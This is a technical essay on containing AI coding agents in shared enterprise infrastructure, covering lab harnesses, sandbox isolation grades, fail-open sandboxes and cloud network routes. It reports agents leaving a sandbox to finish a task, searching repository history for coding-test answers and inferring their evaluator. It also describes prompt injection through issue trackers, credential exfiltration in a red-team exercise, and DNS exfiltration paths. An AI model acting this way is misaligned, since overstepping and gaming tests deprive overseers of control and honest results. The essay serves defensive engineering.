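# Moving AI agent containment from an isolated lab to shared enterprise infrastructure

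## What a lab harness relies on and what a company has instead

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools, running code and reading the results. Nobody knows in advance what code an agent will write, so laboratories that test agents run them inside a sandbox, an execution environment that restricts what the code in it can read, write and contact. Companies now give the same kind of agent everyday work such as fixing bugs, and they face the same problem. Their agents run in the company's cloud estate, which is all the accounts, networks, clusters, servers and services it operates across providers and its own data centres. Containing agents is less convenient there because the estate already hosts other workloads, which have to keep running.

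Containment is the combined set of limits on execution, network access and credentials that apply no matter what the agent tries to do. Training a model to behave well and asking a person to approve each step also lower the risk, but both depend on the model or the person judging each action correctly, and containment is meant to hold when that judgement fails.

### The agent loop and the reasons to contain it

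*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. A program on the user's machine collects the chat history and the list of permitted tools and sends them to the model. If the model's reply selects a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the context and calls the model again, until the task succeeds or fails. The model only produces text, so a file changes or a connection opens only when a program acts on that text. The harness is that program together with the infrastructure that gives the agent its tools and sets its limits.

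The example from here on is a coding agent assigned to fix a bug that a customer reported. It needs the repository that holds the source code, the packages (third-party libraries) the code depends on, a model endpoint (the network address used to reach the language model), and the issue tracker, where the agent will find the bug report and post its fix.

An outsider may write a bug report to misdirect the agent that reads it. Hiding instructions in content to redirect an agent is called prompt injection, and an issue tracker is an obvious place for it because strangers can often write there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a connector to a code host can pass every malware check and still load a text file containing malicious instructions into the model's context.

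The agent may also overstep with no attacker involved, simply in pursuit of its own task. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox in order to finish a job, and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. Its engineers do not expect the problem to fade as models improve: more capable models make fewer mistakes, but they are also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid. (Anthropic counts misuse by the agent's own user as a further risk. The limits on the environment are the same for it.)

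Anthropic's figures suggest why it does not rely on the model or human approval alone. On a prompt injection benchmark, roughly 0.1% of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded, but the success rate rose to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. An automatic check in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, catches about 83% of overeager actions before they happen. Users who had to approve each action approved about 93% of requests. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. In 25 repeats, Claude sent stored credentials to an outside address 24 times. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. All these figures are Anthropic's own, about its own products, which makes the unflattering ones more believable.

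### One run in a lab, from start to deletion

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, runs many of its tests on Inspect, an open-source framework that it built. In August 2025 AISI released a set of isolation plugins for it. The reasoning stands in AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which sorts isolation along three axes:

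- **Tooling**: which tools the model may use, and whether it may execute code at all. The coding agent might get an editor and a test runner but no general command line.
- **Host**: what stops code in the sandbox from escaping to, or damaging, the machine underneath.
- **Network**: which outside systems, the internet included, the sandbox can contact.

Each axis is set separately. A test of coding skill can reasonably give the agent a full command line and no network, while a different test might give it a web browser but no ability to run code. The plugins for the host axis range from lightweight to heavyweight. One runs containers, which are packaged processes that share the host's operating-system kernel, on a single machine. Another runs them on Kubernetes, the common system for scheduling containers across a cluster, and a third uses full virtual machines for high-risk work.

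A run begins when a researcher writes the task, before the agent exists. For the coding agent, one test problem (a "sample" in Inspect) would hold the bug report, the repository's files and a check for whether the fix works. According to *Sandboxing*, part of AISI's Inspect manual, every sample gets its own sandbox, even if the researcher defined the sandbox once for the whole task. Inspect starts the container from an image, a frozen copy of an operating system with its programs, then copies in the sample's files and runs a setup script if there is one.

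Once the loop starts, Inspect stays outside the sandbox. It calls the model, receives a request for a command, sends that command into the sandbox and passes the output back, up to a default limit of 10 megabytes. Everything that happens inside therefore begins with a call from outside. AISI considers this a security advantage, but adds that sandboxed agents may one day try to attack Inspect's code through the output they send back. AISI's engineers are still working on this problem.

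If the researcher supplies no configuration, Inspect generates one that gives the sandbox no network access. AISI documents two limits to this protection. First, a researcher's own configuration replaces the generated one entirely, including the network setting, and Docker, the container software, allows outbound internet access by default. A researcher who only wants to give the container more memory can therefore open the network by accident. Second, the setting covers only what runs inside the container, so a web-search tool, or a custom tool whose code runs alongside Inspect, can still reach the internet.

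Some tasks do need the network. For these, the sandbox sits on a network segment, a part of a network whose traffic to and from other parts somebody controls. In the simplest lab setup, the segment is a private virtual network for one project's containers. Traffic that leaves the sandbox or the segment is called egress. A default-deny policy blocks everything except the destinations or actions on an allowlist. All outbound traffic must pass through an egress proxy, which applies the allowlist and allows, refuses, changes or logs each request. The coding agent's allowlist would name the code host, the package registry, the model endpoint and the issue tracker, and the proxy would refuse requests to anything else.

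Anthropic came to treat each entry on that list as permission to use every function available at the address. If the coding agent can contact the issue tracker to read one report, it can also post comments and upload attachments there, unless a control narrower than the list of destinations prevents it.

Existing tools offer this arrangement as preset levels. Docker's *Policies*, the manual for its agent sandboxes, describes a setup in which web traffic can leave only through a proxy on the host. The user picks a starting policy, which can be "Open", "Locked Down", or a middle option that blocks traffic by default but allows common developer sites. *Sandbox network isolation*, from METR, a research organisation that measures what agents can do, describes "standard" and "strict" levels for its evaluation platform, Hawk. When the default is "strict", Hawk will not load a task that opens its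 own route out of the sandbox. To run such a task, a researcher must either list the domains it needs in the evaluation set's settings or switch the whole set back to "standard".

While the agent works, Inspect's trace log records the start and end of each command Inspect runs in the sandbox, along with the control commands it sends to Docker. A researcher can search the log for commands that hung or failed. When the task ends, Inspect deletes the containers, images and networks unless the researcher chooses to keep the sandbox for debugging. If an interrupted cleanup leaves some behind, the researcher can remove them with a separate command that AISI provides.

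The coding agent could complete this run without outbound network access because the harness met each of the agent's four needs some other way. A company mostly cannot do the same.

| What the agent needs | In the lab run | In the company |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Files that the harness copies in at the start | A live code host, which the agent reads from and sends changes to |
| Packages | Already in the image | A public registry, or a package mirror (an internal server that fetches and stores packages), with needs that change as the work goes on |
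| Model endpoint | Inspect calls it from outside the sandbox | Often the agent program calls it from wherever it runs |
| Issue tracker | The text of one report, in the prompt | A live service where colleagues and customers write |

The sandbox is also only one part of what a lab runs. AISI's Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, divides the infrastructure behind its evaluations into five layers. Evaluate is the testing framework. Isolate matches containment to the risk of the work. Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that the organisation can audit the calls and control their cost. Run is the platform researchers work from, including its machines and data. Scale supplies the computing power to host the largest openly available models. In AISI's experience, teams that attempt serious evaluation build much of this from scratch and rarely document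 it.

Chainguard's *This Shit is Hard* describes how image builds, package updates and a wave of agents at the software-security vendor all came to need a safe place to run more or less arbitrary code. Its engineers built one shared service for all of them, reasoning that teams that each solve isolation alone repeat each other's mistakes. A company that copies only the lab's sandbox gets one of five layers. For the coding agent, it would lack at least Connect, the layer that records what goes to the model.

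### What the lab takes for granted

The lab run is tidy because the lab has one owner, a known set of tasks, no real users or data, disposable state, and the freedom to stop everything. These conditions are easy to leave out of a plan to copy the lab's security controls because they aren't security controls themselves.

A lab can decide who is in charge. AISI wrote its guidance so that senior responsible owners and technical leads can agree on the mitigations for each evaluation. METR built a similar hierarchy into its Hawk software, where the operator sets the default level of restriction and a single item in an evaluation set can be stricter than the set but never looser. In a company, a product team may own the coding agent's repository, a platform team the cluster, a network team the firewall and the IT department the laptop, while an outside supplier runs the issue tracker. None of them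 can set the agent's limits alone, and their requirements can conflict. Anthropic faced such a conflict with Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that works inside a virtual machine. Customers' security teams asked why their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. The isolation that contained the agent also blocked their monitoring. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

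The second condition, a known set of tasks, is only partly true even in a lab. AISI says it is hard to predict which tools a model will need in a long task, but an evaluator at least writes the task and can rewrite it. In a company, developers bring the coding agent new work every day, and a new bug may need a library that nobody has listed. The list also goes out of date when the work stays the same. *Every layer counts* (2026), from Red Hat, which sells Kubernetes software, notes that standard Kubernetes network rules take numeric addresses and that the outside services agents use often change theirs.

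A coding agent is useful because it has access to real data. Anthropic holds that without access to the user's files, command line and network, such an agent is of limited use. A company can still narrow that access. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* describes a sandbox that contains the working copy of one project, but none of the developer's other files and no secrets the developer hasn't passed in. The agent is still working on real code, though, whereas a lab would give it a copy of a repository that nobody depends on.

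Companies also lack the lab's disposable state. A developer's laptop lasts for years, and some companies reuse their build runners, the machines that compile and test code automatically, from one job to the next. Anthropic observes that a growing share of an agent's context also survives between sessions, in memory features, instruction files and mounted folders. If a hidden instruction gets into one of those, the agent loads it again at every start, whereas in a lab, deleting the sandbox would have removed it.

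The last condition gets little attention, but losing it may do the most harm. When something unexpected breaks in an Inspect run, the sample fails with an error, and the researcher fixes the fault and runs it again. Anthropic first built Claude Cowork with the entire agent inside the virtual machine, so any failure at startup made the whole product unusable. It then moved the agent loop outside and kept code execution inside. In Anthropic's judgement this weakened security only slightly, because the virtual machine still enforces file and network limits on the code. The result resembles Inspect's layout, which AISI had chosen for security, modularity and scale. Reliability and security favoured the same design here, but they will sometimes conflict. For example, a company whose billing system shares a network with its agents cannot shut that network down to investigate one of them.

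Containment is harder when the coding agent can run in many places. It could run on a laptop, on a build runner, in a pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers) on a cluster that serves customers, or in a second cloud inherited through an acquisition. It may also need a database on a server too old for any modern sandbox software. Each place has different controls, and some are missing until somebody adds them. AWS's *Agent sandbox* lists isolation from the host's kernel and enforcement of an egress policy as requirements for code written by a model, and a default Kubernetes pod provides neither. Even Anthropic, with a single engineering organisation, ended up with three containment designs for three products.

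### What penetration testers found in two company systems

Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested two proprietary agent products in 2025 to see whether products held to stricter coding standards and formal review were safer than the open-source agents most earlier research had studied. They published their results in 2026, finding that these two products were not safer.

One product was an assistant similar to the running example. It took a bug report and a copy of the repository, located the fault and proposed a fix for a developer to review. Its application logic ran in the company's internal production clusters, and its models ran on separate, isolated machines. The testers used an instance in an isolated pre-production environment. Once they had code running in the assistant's container, they could connect from it to their own external server. They could also reach internal resources,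 including cloud storage with copies of other repositories whose owners used the assistant.

The other product let customers build and publish their own chatbots, and ran their code in a Kubernetes container. Nothing restricted outbound traffic. The container could access sensitive resources on the host, and it held certificates and the addresses of internal services, which an intruder could use to reach other systems. Data from earlier sessions remained in later ones, so one customer might have read another's data. Eykholt and colleagues write that both systems gave agents excessive privileges, unrestricted access to files and open outbound connections.

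The testers' interviews with the developers are at least as useful as the findings. The bug-fixing team believed that a user who submits an issue to the agent has consented to whatever the agent then does. The testers also encountered the assumption that the existing cloud infrastructure was safe enough because it had already hosted ordinary applications. Its monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service, not an outside address. A perimeter designed for applications that do what their developers programmed them to do does little to contain an agent running code that an outsider's text may have shaped.

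Two unnamed products tested by one team cannot show how common such defaults are, and either may have changed since 2025. But there is similar evidence from other sources. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw in February 2026 and found that its main session ran without a sandbox by default, typically with all the user's privileges. Red Hat reports that Kubernetes automatically gives each pod a cluster credential that most agent pods never need. The IBM team advises allowing outbound access only to endpoints that someone has explicitly authorised, which amounts to a default-deny policy.

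### Labs share infrastructure too

The lab in this comparison is partly idealised. AISI's researchers share a platform in Amazon's cloud, and *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which the institute published in July 2026, describes a test of it. For two weeks, AISI engineers ran several advanced models against a staging copy of the platform, giving them an ordinary researcher's access to start with. The models found flaws that nobody had noticed, including one, since fixed, that let a user reach other users' workloads and data. One model found that flaw for less than £150 in usage fees. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, though a more advanced one detected some of it.

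AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a sandbox on the same platform that also revealed more than its builders intended. The agent's only outside access was through internal proxies to language models, but it still worked out which organisation was running it.

The difference between AISI's lab and a company is therefore one of degree. AISI had several tenants on one platform, trusted internal services and a monitoring gap, all of which the IBM team also found in commercial products. It also had a complete staging copy with no real data, where the agents could cause damage without disrupting anyone's work, and an engineering team with the authority to fix what they found.

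## Isolating agent code on machines that other workloads use

Agent code that escapes its sandbox in a well-run lab reaches a machine that holds little besides other test runs, but on a company machine it might reach a billing job or a developer's private keys. How far it gets usually depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file or send a network packet, and on an ordinary machine all programs share one kernel. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of that shared kernel the agent's code can reach.

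### Four grades of isolation, weakest first

Process restrictions are the lightest form of isolation. The agent's code runs as an ordinary program, and the kernel blocks its access to certain files, network ports or system calls. Linux has two such features, Landlock and seccomp, which users can apply to their own programs without special rights. The host needs little more than a recent kernel. The agent's code still shares that kernel, and any resource the rules leave open, with everything else on the machine.

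A container gives agent code its own view of files, processes and the network. Setting it up requires container software on the host and usually someone with administrator rights. Containers on the same host still share one kernel, so a kernel bug that affects one container affects them all (*Tracekit Box*, 2026).

gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel in between. It is a user-space kernel, meaning an ordinary program that intercepts the container's system calls and does the kernel's work for it. Neighbours still share the host kernel underneath, but the agent's code no longer talks to it directly, so an attacker would need to defeat gVisor as well. A platform team installs gVisor on the machine, after which Kubernetes can select it for individual pods.

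A lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, gives the code its own kernel, which the processor's virtualisation features isolate from the host's. Workloads on the same machine share only the hardware and the software that manages the virtual machines. Firecracker is one such manager, and it emulates only a few devices. Kata Containers runs each pod inside a lightweight virtual machine, while Kubernetes still treats it as a pod. Both need hardware virtualisation on the host, which some rented cloud machines lack because they are already virtual machines.

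Stronger isolation doesn't protect anything the company deliberately passes in. If a developer mounts a home directory inside a virtual machine, the files in it are as exposed as they were before. The isolation software is also one more thing the company has to trust and patch. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) names a flaw in that software as the risk that remains when malicious generated code runs under gVisor or Kata.

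### What each grade costs

In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) timed their own process sandbox against Docker and against no sandbox, using Redis as the test load on one six-core workstation. Their start-up times for gVisor and Firecracker are approximate figures from a comparison table, not results of those tests. The figure for gVisor's runtime overhead comes from *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes an agent deployment in healthcare.

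| Grade | Start-up | Cost while running |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions (Sandlock) | About 5 ms more than no sandbox | Redis throughput unchanged, within measurement noise |
| Container (Docker) | About 44 times Sandlock's 6 ms total, so roughly 260 ms | About 76% of normal Redis throughput |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | About 200 ms (approximate) | 2–5 ms per new network connection; 20–40% on sequential file reads |
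| Lightweight virtual machine (Firecracker) | About 100 ms (approximate); "low hundreds of milliseconds" in *Tracekit Box* | – |

One of Sandlock's two authors works for the company behind it, so independent replication would be useful. The table omits Kata because few measurements of it exist. Podala Narasimha lists measuring Kata's slowdown among the experiments still to do.

Whether start-up time matters depends on how often it recurs. Wang and Zheng note that a single task may run dozens of short commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, starting a fresh Docker container for each would take nearly 8 seconds of every minute, while Sandlock would take about 0.15 seconds. If a company keeps one container for the whole session, the quarter-second delay happens only once and is negligible.

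Isolation often adds little to an agent's total running time, because the agent spends most of that time waiting for the model. In the healthcare deployment, isolation adds milliseconds per connection, while a model's reply takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. *Airlock* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a heavier design. Its baseline already ran the agent in a confidential virtual machine, which shields its memory from the host. Airlock's additional protection raised the local computing time per task from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, or 33%, but the total time only from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Model calls took more than 70% of the total time in both set-ups.

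*Caging the Agents* dismisses gVisor's slower file reads because its agents don't wait on files, but a coding agent does when it compiles a large repository and runs its test suite. Podala Narasimha warns that gVisor slows work with many system calls. Wang and Zheng give the same warning and add that some build tools may not run properly under it. A company should time its own test suite under gVisor before moving build jobs there.

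Preparing the sandbox can take far longer than starting it. *Readie* (2026) attributes long start-up times to the packages and datasets that a sandbox has to load before the agent's script can run. Its system uses saved sandbox states and learns what they should contain, whereas other systems rely on people to choose the contents. In a test on 15,000 scripts, this shortened both start-up and total time. GitLab's *Configure flow execution* describes a simpler version of the idea, an image with two of GitLab's command-line tools already installed, which saves 15 to 20 seconds per job. That saving is more than fifty times the start-up time of a Docker container in Wang and Zheng's test.

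A warm pool hides the remaining wait. The platform starts several sandboxes in advance and assigns one when a session begins. The company pays for the idle sandboxes, and it gains little if each one still has to download packages. The platform also has to delete every sandbox after use. Podala Narasimha warns that a sandbox that persists across users can carry contamination between sessions.

### What managed clusters provide

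Podala Narasimha's October 2026 paper, a reference architecture for agents on Kubernetes, compares the managed services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It is a design paper by one independent researcher and contains no measurements of attacks, speed or cost. The entries below are based on Narasimha's reading of provider documentation in late 2026. Availability varies by region and cluster version, so a platform team should check the entries against its own clusters.

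| | Amazon EKS | Azure AKS | Google GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation beyond a container | No managed option; the customer installs gVisor or Kata on suitable machines | Managed Kata, on machines that run Azure Linux | Managed gVisor |
| Creating and assigning sandboxes | Open-source Agent Sandbox | Open-source Agent Sandbox, with a documented Kata example | Managed version of Agent Sandbox, with warm pools |

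Agent Sandbox is a Kubernetes community project that lets a cluster treat a sandbox as a standard object, with templates and warm pools. Google says its managed version can supply a sandbox in under a second, and that version blocks the sandbox's network traffic by default. According to Podala Narasimha, EKS customers have to install and patch the kernel isolation that AWS's guidance calls for.

A company with clusters on all three services therefore can't standardise on one managed runtime. If it picks gVisor, it takes on installation and patching at Amazon and gives up the managed option at Microsoft. If it picks Kata, it gives up Google's. Podala Narasimha would let the runtime vary and keep the rest of the sandbox definition the same everywhere: no cluster credential, no administrator user, a read-only system disk, and limits on memory and processor time. This seems the right division,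 although the company then has to test its agents' tools under both runtimes. (The providers' network rules differ as well.)

### Machines where nobody has administrator rights

Sandlock is meant for developers on locked-down workstations, who can't install gVisor or reconfigure the host. It needs no administrator rights or images, and it wraps each command an agent issues without changing the agent.

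When the agent requests a command, Sandlock creates a new process and holds it before the command loads. Sandlock uses Landlock and seccomp to install rules known in advance in the kernel, such as which folders the command may read. When a decision depends on what the command tries to do, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a separate program outside the sandbox. For example, if the command tries to connect to a host, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy against the allowlist and uses that copy to make the connection, so the command can't swap in another address after the check.

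The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a run. The coding agent needs network access to install packages, but in many projects it doesn't need it to run the tests afterwards. Sandlock can detect when the test runner starts and let the program that launched the sandbox withdraw network access for the rest of the run. It can also hold file changes in a separate layer until that program accepts or discards them. A lab can discard an agent's changes by deleting the machine, and the separate layer makes up a little for not being able to do that on a laptop that holds years of someone's work.

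Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of file, network and resource limits, and all ten gave the results the policy required. The checks show that the rules work as written, but not that they would withstand an attacker. Python, Node, make and the test tool pytest ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders. A small network exchange took 55 microseconds when the supervisor had to handle each message, compared with 20 without a sandbox. Docker added no delay. The supervisor's delay would be unnoticeable next to a model call, which takes about a second.

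Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later. It will not start on an older kernel, such as an old database server might have, because it would have to run with weaker rules. Its memory and processor limits depend on the supervisor's own accounting, so they work better against buggy code than against code written to exhaust the machine. It is not designed to protect against kernel flaws. Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a microVM for hostile code from several tenants.

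### Laptops and build runners

Agents are awkward to isolate on laptops because they start with so much access. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that coding agents run command-line tools with the user's permissions. Many developers also work on Macs, where Landlock and seccomp don't exist. *SideKernel* (2026) compares five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on macOS by checking each for 23 capabilities. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel itself passed 19 checks, and the other three passed 12 each. The paper warns against generalising from this, since the products serve different purposes and SideKernel is the paper's own. Still, even the best two failed four checks each, and developers have a reason to work outside a sandbox that can't do what they need.

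A company can also move the agent off the laptop. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* proposes a virtual machine for each user, with default-deny egress and central logging, and adds a second sandbox inside the virtual machine in a later phase. This is a vendor's design and relies on the vendor's own software, but the order is sensible because the outer boundary is set up first and doesn't depend on how anyone configures the agent.

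Build runners have a different problem because some agent software is written to run alone on a machine. GitHub's agentic workflows are designed to run each job on a fresh virtual machine, and *Running GitHub Agentic Workflows (gh-aw) on self-hosted runners*, from a third-party project, lists the conflicts that occur when several jobs share a host. The jobs use the same folder, which each one deletes during setup, and the same network ports and container names. The project solves this by giving each runner its own privileged container with a separate copy of Docker inside.

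That fix keeps the jobs from colliding but weakens the boundary around them, because a privileged container runs without most of the container software's usual restrictions. GitLab warns in its installation manual that such a container can mount files from the host, and advises running nothing important beside it. A privileged container is acceptable on a virtual machine that the company deletes after the job, but on a long-lived host that also runs other teams' builds, it removes much of the isolation the company wanted from a container.

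### Which grade for which agent

The choice of isolation depends on who else uses the machine and whose text or code the agent handles. An agent that only calls a few approved tools and never runs code it has written can reasonably stay in a well-configured container, because most of its risk lies in the tools and their credentials. Process restrictions suit a coding agent on a developer's own Linux workstation, since it runs many short commands and shares the machine with that developer's files. On a Mac, the same agent needs a microVM.

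On a build runner, the same agent should get a fresh virtual machine for each job. *Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker for this, as the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give each job its own machine. On a cluster that also serves customers, the practical choice is gVisor or Kata, whichever the provider maintains. If the company has to install one itself, it should run the agents on a separate group of machines. A product that runs code for outside customers needs at least a separate virtual machine for each customer, and the company should delete that machine between sessions to avoid the leftover data that Eykholt and colleagues found. The agent can run on a different machine from the old server and reach the database over a single restricted connection.

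The company should also enforce isolation outside the agent's own software. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examines four OpenClaw-type assistants, including one that wraps an existing agent in a secure runtime. In all four, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes untrusted input. Several protections failed in practice, and safe operation required detailed knowledge and careful configuration.

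### When the sandbox does not start

GitLab, which hosts code and runs automated builds, offers agents that it calls flows. According to GitLab, a flow started from the website runs on a build runner, while one started from a code editor runs on the developer's machine. On runners, GitLab wraps the flow in Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, a process-level sandbox that filters network requests by domain and restricts file access. GitLab made this generally available in version 18.8.

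As of November 2026, GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* lists three conditions for using the sandbox: the flow must run on a runner; the image must contain the Sandbox Runtime, as GitLab's default image does; and the job must be able to create the separate views of users and files that the sandbox relies on. In July 2026, the manual stated the last condition as a requirement that the runner be in privileged mode. Platform teams therefore had to weaken the outer container's isolation to use the sandbox inside it, with the risk to other workloads that GitLab's installation manual describes.

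The July manual also listed GitLab's "hardened" image, intended for security-sensitive environments, as running without a sandbox. GitLab has since changed this, and its *Configure images for flow execution* describes a hardened image that includes the Sandbox Runtime and relies on Linux features available to ordinary users. The default image still runs as the administrator.

If a condition fails, the flow runs without the control, and the only sign is a warning in the job's log. GitLab calls this a graceful fallback and says that flows should continue to execute. In security terms, the control fails open, whereas one that fails closed would stop the workload. The network policy no longer applies, including an administrator's company-wide settings, so the flow can contact anything the runner can.

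A team whose project needs a particular version of Python might replace the default image with a standard Python one, without realizing that it lacks the Sandbox Runtime and that network policies have no effect without it. The complete example configuration file in GitLab's July manual has this problem. It names a standard Python image and sets a network policy, but never installs the Sandbox Runtime. By the manual's own rules, that policy would have no effect.

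GitLab's May 2026 documentation described only the fallback. The November version also describes a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail instead. An administrator can switch it on for a whole GitLab installation, and an owner can switch it on for a top-level group of projects. Individual projects can't switch it off.

GitLab acknowledges that this setting can't guarantee isolation for a project that brings its own image or setup script. The setting checks for the Sandbox Runtime's command inside the job, and such a project decides what that command is. Setup scripts are also a weakness because they run before the sandbox starts, with the access tokens of whoever triggered the flow, according to GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution*. GitLab recommends that a trusted reviewer approve every change to the file that contains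 them.

Failing closed can also block legitimate work, as happened at GitLab in June 2026. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) reports that a change to the default configuration conflicted with the sandbox's proxy, which did not support a type of connection that the flows needed. Projects on the default set-up couldn't start flows while the sandbox was active, but projects with custom set-ups were unaffected. An administrator under pressure to restore service might well have switched the sandbox off. For an agent that reads text from strangers, a stopped job is still better than one that runs without a sandbox, provided that somebody is available to repair the sandbox.

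GitLab advises restricting outbound traffic for jobs that might run unprotected, using a firewall on the runner's host or a Kubernetes network policy. Both operate outside the job, so they apply regardless of which image the project picks or whether the sandbox has started.

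## Rebuilding a dedicated network segment in a shared cloud

A firewall outside the job can stop only the traffic that passes through it, which in a lab is all of the traffic. The lab's engineers create an empty virtual network, put the sandboxes in it and add one route, which leads to the egress proxy. The segment's protection comes mostly from having no other routes, so a packet for any other destination can't be delivered even if the filter rules contain a mistake.

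Engineers add routes to a company's network over many years, each for a good reason but hardly any with agents in mind. A coding agent that starts in that network might be able to use any of those routes. The company can either build a new network without them or keep the old one and block them with rules.

### Routes that a company network adds

Peering joins two virtual networks so machines in one can send packets to machines in the other. Companies with dozens of networks often attach them to a transit hub, a central router that can pass traffic between all of them. A virtual private network (VPN) or a leased line then connects these networks to the company's own data centres. A coding agent in a network attached to the hub may therefore have an unintended path to the payroll system or an old database server.

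Hiding a server's name doesn't close a network route to it. According to AWS's *Understanding Amazon DNS*, machines on the far side of a VPN can't look up the private names a company defines for a virtual network. If the route exists, they can still send packets to the server's IP address.

Private links connect a virtual network to a cloud provider's own services, such as file storage or a model endpoint, without crossing the public internet. The service itself is still shared with the provider's other customers, so a private link alone does not provide isolation. AWS notes that the default policy on these links grants full access. A company has to replace it with a policy that names the permitted identities and the actions each may perform.

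Nearly every workload needs the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns host names into numeric addresses. AWS builds a name server into its virtual networks, and a company can't filter traffic to that server with the network's ordinary firewall rules. The queries also travel privately, so network monitoring doesn't capture them. Software can use these lookups to send data out by encoding it in the requested name, which the name server passes on to other servers. AWS sells a separate filter for DNS queries. AWS's *How Resolver DNS Firewall works* describes its lists of names to allow or block and its advanced rules, which check lookups for hidden data. Names can also reveal information to an agent, as when an agent identified AISI from inside its sandbox using internal names and certificates.

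Cloud machines can also query an instance metadata service, at a fixed local address, for information about themselves, often including their own credentials. Route tables don't control traffic to this address. AWS applies a single limit of 1,024 packets per second to metadata requests, name lookups and a few similar services combined, and will not raise it. An agent that floods one of these services could therefore leave other workloads on the same machine without name resolution. Pods that use AWS's newer ways of issuing credentials don't need the metadata service, so a platform team can block it for agents.

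IPv6, the newer address system, can double the number of paths to check. AWS's *Limit Pod traffic with Kubernetes network policies* explains that an EKS cluster applies rules for either IPv4 or IPv6 and ignores rules for the other. An IPv6 cluster can still give its pods access to IPv4 addresses through a second network interface, but the policies cover only the first.

Finally, a network may have internet access by default. Each AWS account normally comes with a default network that has a route to the internet. In a network that engineers build themselves, a new subnet uses the main route table unless someone assigns it another. If the main table has a route to the internet, an engineer who hurriedly adds a subnet for agents may give it that route without noticing.

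### How the controls combine

A security group is a list of permitted connections attached to a machine's network interface. On AWS, a new group permits all outbound traffic until somebody removes the default rule. The group tracks connections, so replies to permitted requests don't need their own rule. Tracking has a capacity limit, and AWS's *Resolver endpoint scaling* warns that a high volume of DNS queries can exceed it on the interfaces that forward them, causing some queries to be lost. Pods on the same machine usually share its interface, so the coding agent gets the same permissions as its neighbours unless the platform team assigns security groups to individual pods.

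A Kubernetes network policy applies to pods, which it selects by label. Pods have no network restrictions by default, but once a policy for outbound traffic selects a pod, the cluster blocks any outbound traffic from it that no policy permits. On EKS, a small program in the machine's kernel enforces this at the pod's own interface. AWS lists several places where this doesn't work, including Windows machines and Fargate, the service that runs pods without the customer managing any machines. Policies also have no effect on standalone pods, which somebody starts directly and not through a Kubernetes object that manages them. An engineer could easily start a one-off sandbox this way, and the agent in it would have no network policy. A 2024 version of AWS's *Network Policy FAQ* says that EKS records an error for an unsupported policy and doesn't enforce it, so the control fails open, as GitLab's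 sandbox does.

A central firewall can inspect more of each connection and lets a security team manage rules in one place, but it only covers traffic that the route tables send to it. Two pods in one cluster, for example, can normally exchange packets without passing through the company's firewall. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), a planning guide from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes the same limitation for network devices in general.

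The controls stand one behind another, and a packet needs permission from each one it meets. Within the first two, however, a single permissive rule is enough. The set of destinations an agent can contact is roughly:

*routed destinations* ∩ (*policy 1* ∪ *policy 2* ∪ …) ∩ (*group 1* ∪ *group 2* ∪ …) ∩ *firewall*

Here ∩ keeps only what both sides permit, and ∪ adds the permissions together. If a packet doesn't pass through the firewall, the last term drops out.

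Suppose the platform team writes a policy that lets the coding agent contact only one internal server. Another team then permits every pod in the same namespace (a named division of a cluster) to send metrics to an outside monitoring service. Both policies select the agent's pod, so the agent can now also contact the monitoring service. Anyone who reviews the platform team's policy will find it as strict as before, because nobody edited it.

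Cluster-wide rules can prevent this. AWS calls its version a cluster network policy and evaluates the rules in tiers. An administrator's "deny" rule blocks matching traffic even if the namespace permits it. If no "deny" rule matches, AWS checks the administrator's "allow" rules, then the namespace's policies, and finally a set of defaults that namespaces may override. An administrator can also explicitly leave a decision to the namespace.

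AWS's description of the "allow" rules contradicts itself. AWS first says that a match ends the evaluation, then says that a namespace can further restrict traffic an administrator has allowed. If the first statement is right, an old company-wide "allow" rule written for ordinary applications also lets the agents reach the destinations it covers, however strict their own namespace's rules are. A platform team should test this on its own cluster before relying on either statement.

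### Why rules with numeric addresses fail

*Layer 3 Policies*, from the manual for Cilium, an open-source network plugin for Kubernetes, calls rules based on IP addresses a last resort because they need stable addresses. As Red Hat noted, the outside services that agents use often lack stable addresses. Microsoft's *Enhance the security and operational capabilities of your Azure Kubernetes Service* cites this problem as the reason for offering rules based on domain names.

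When a model provider moves its endpoint to a new address, an address rule can block the agent from reaching it, which somebody will notice quickly. The rule can also keep allowing access to the old address, which the cloud provider may have given to another customer, and this is likely to go unnoticed.

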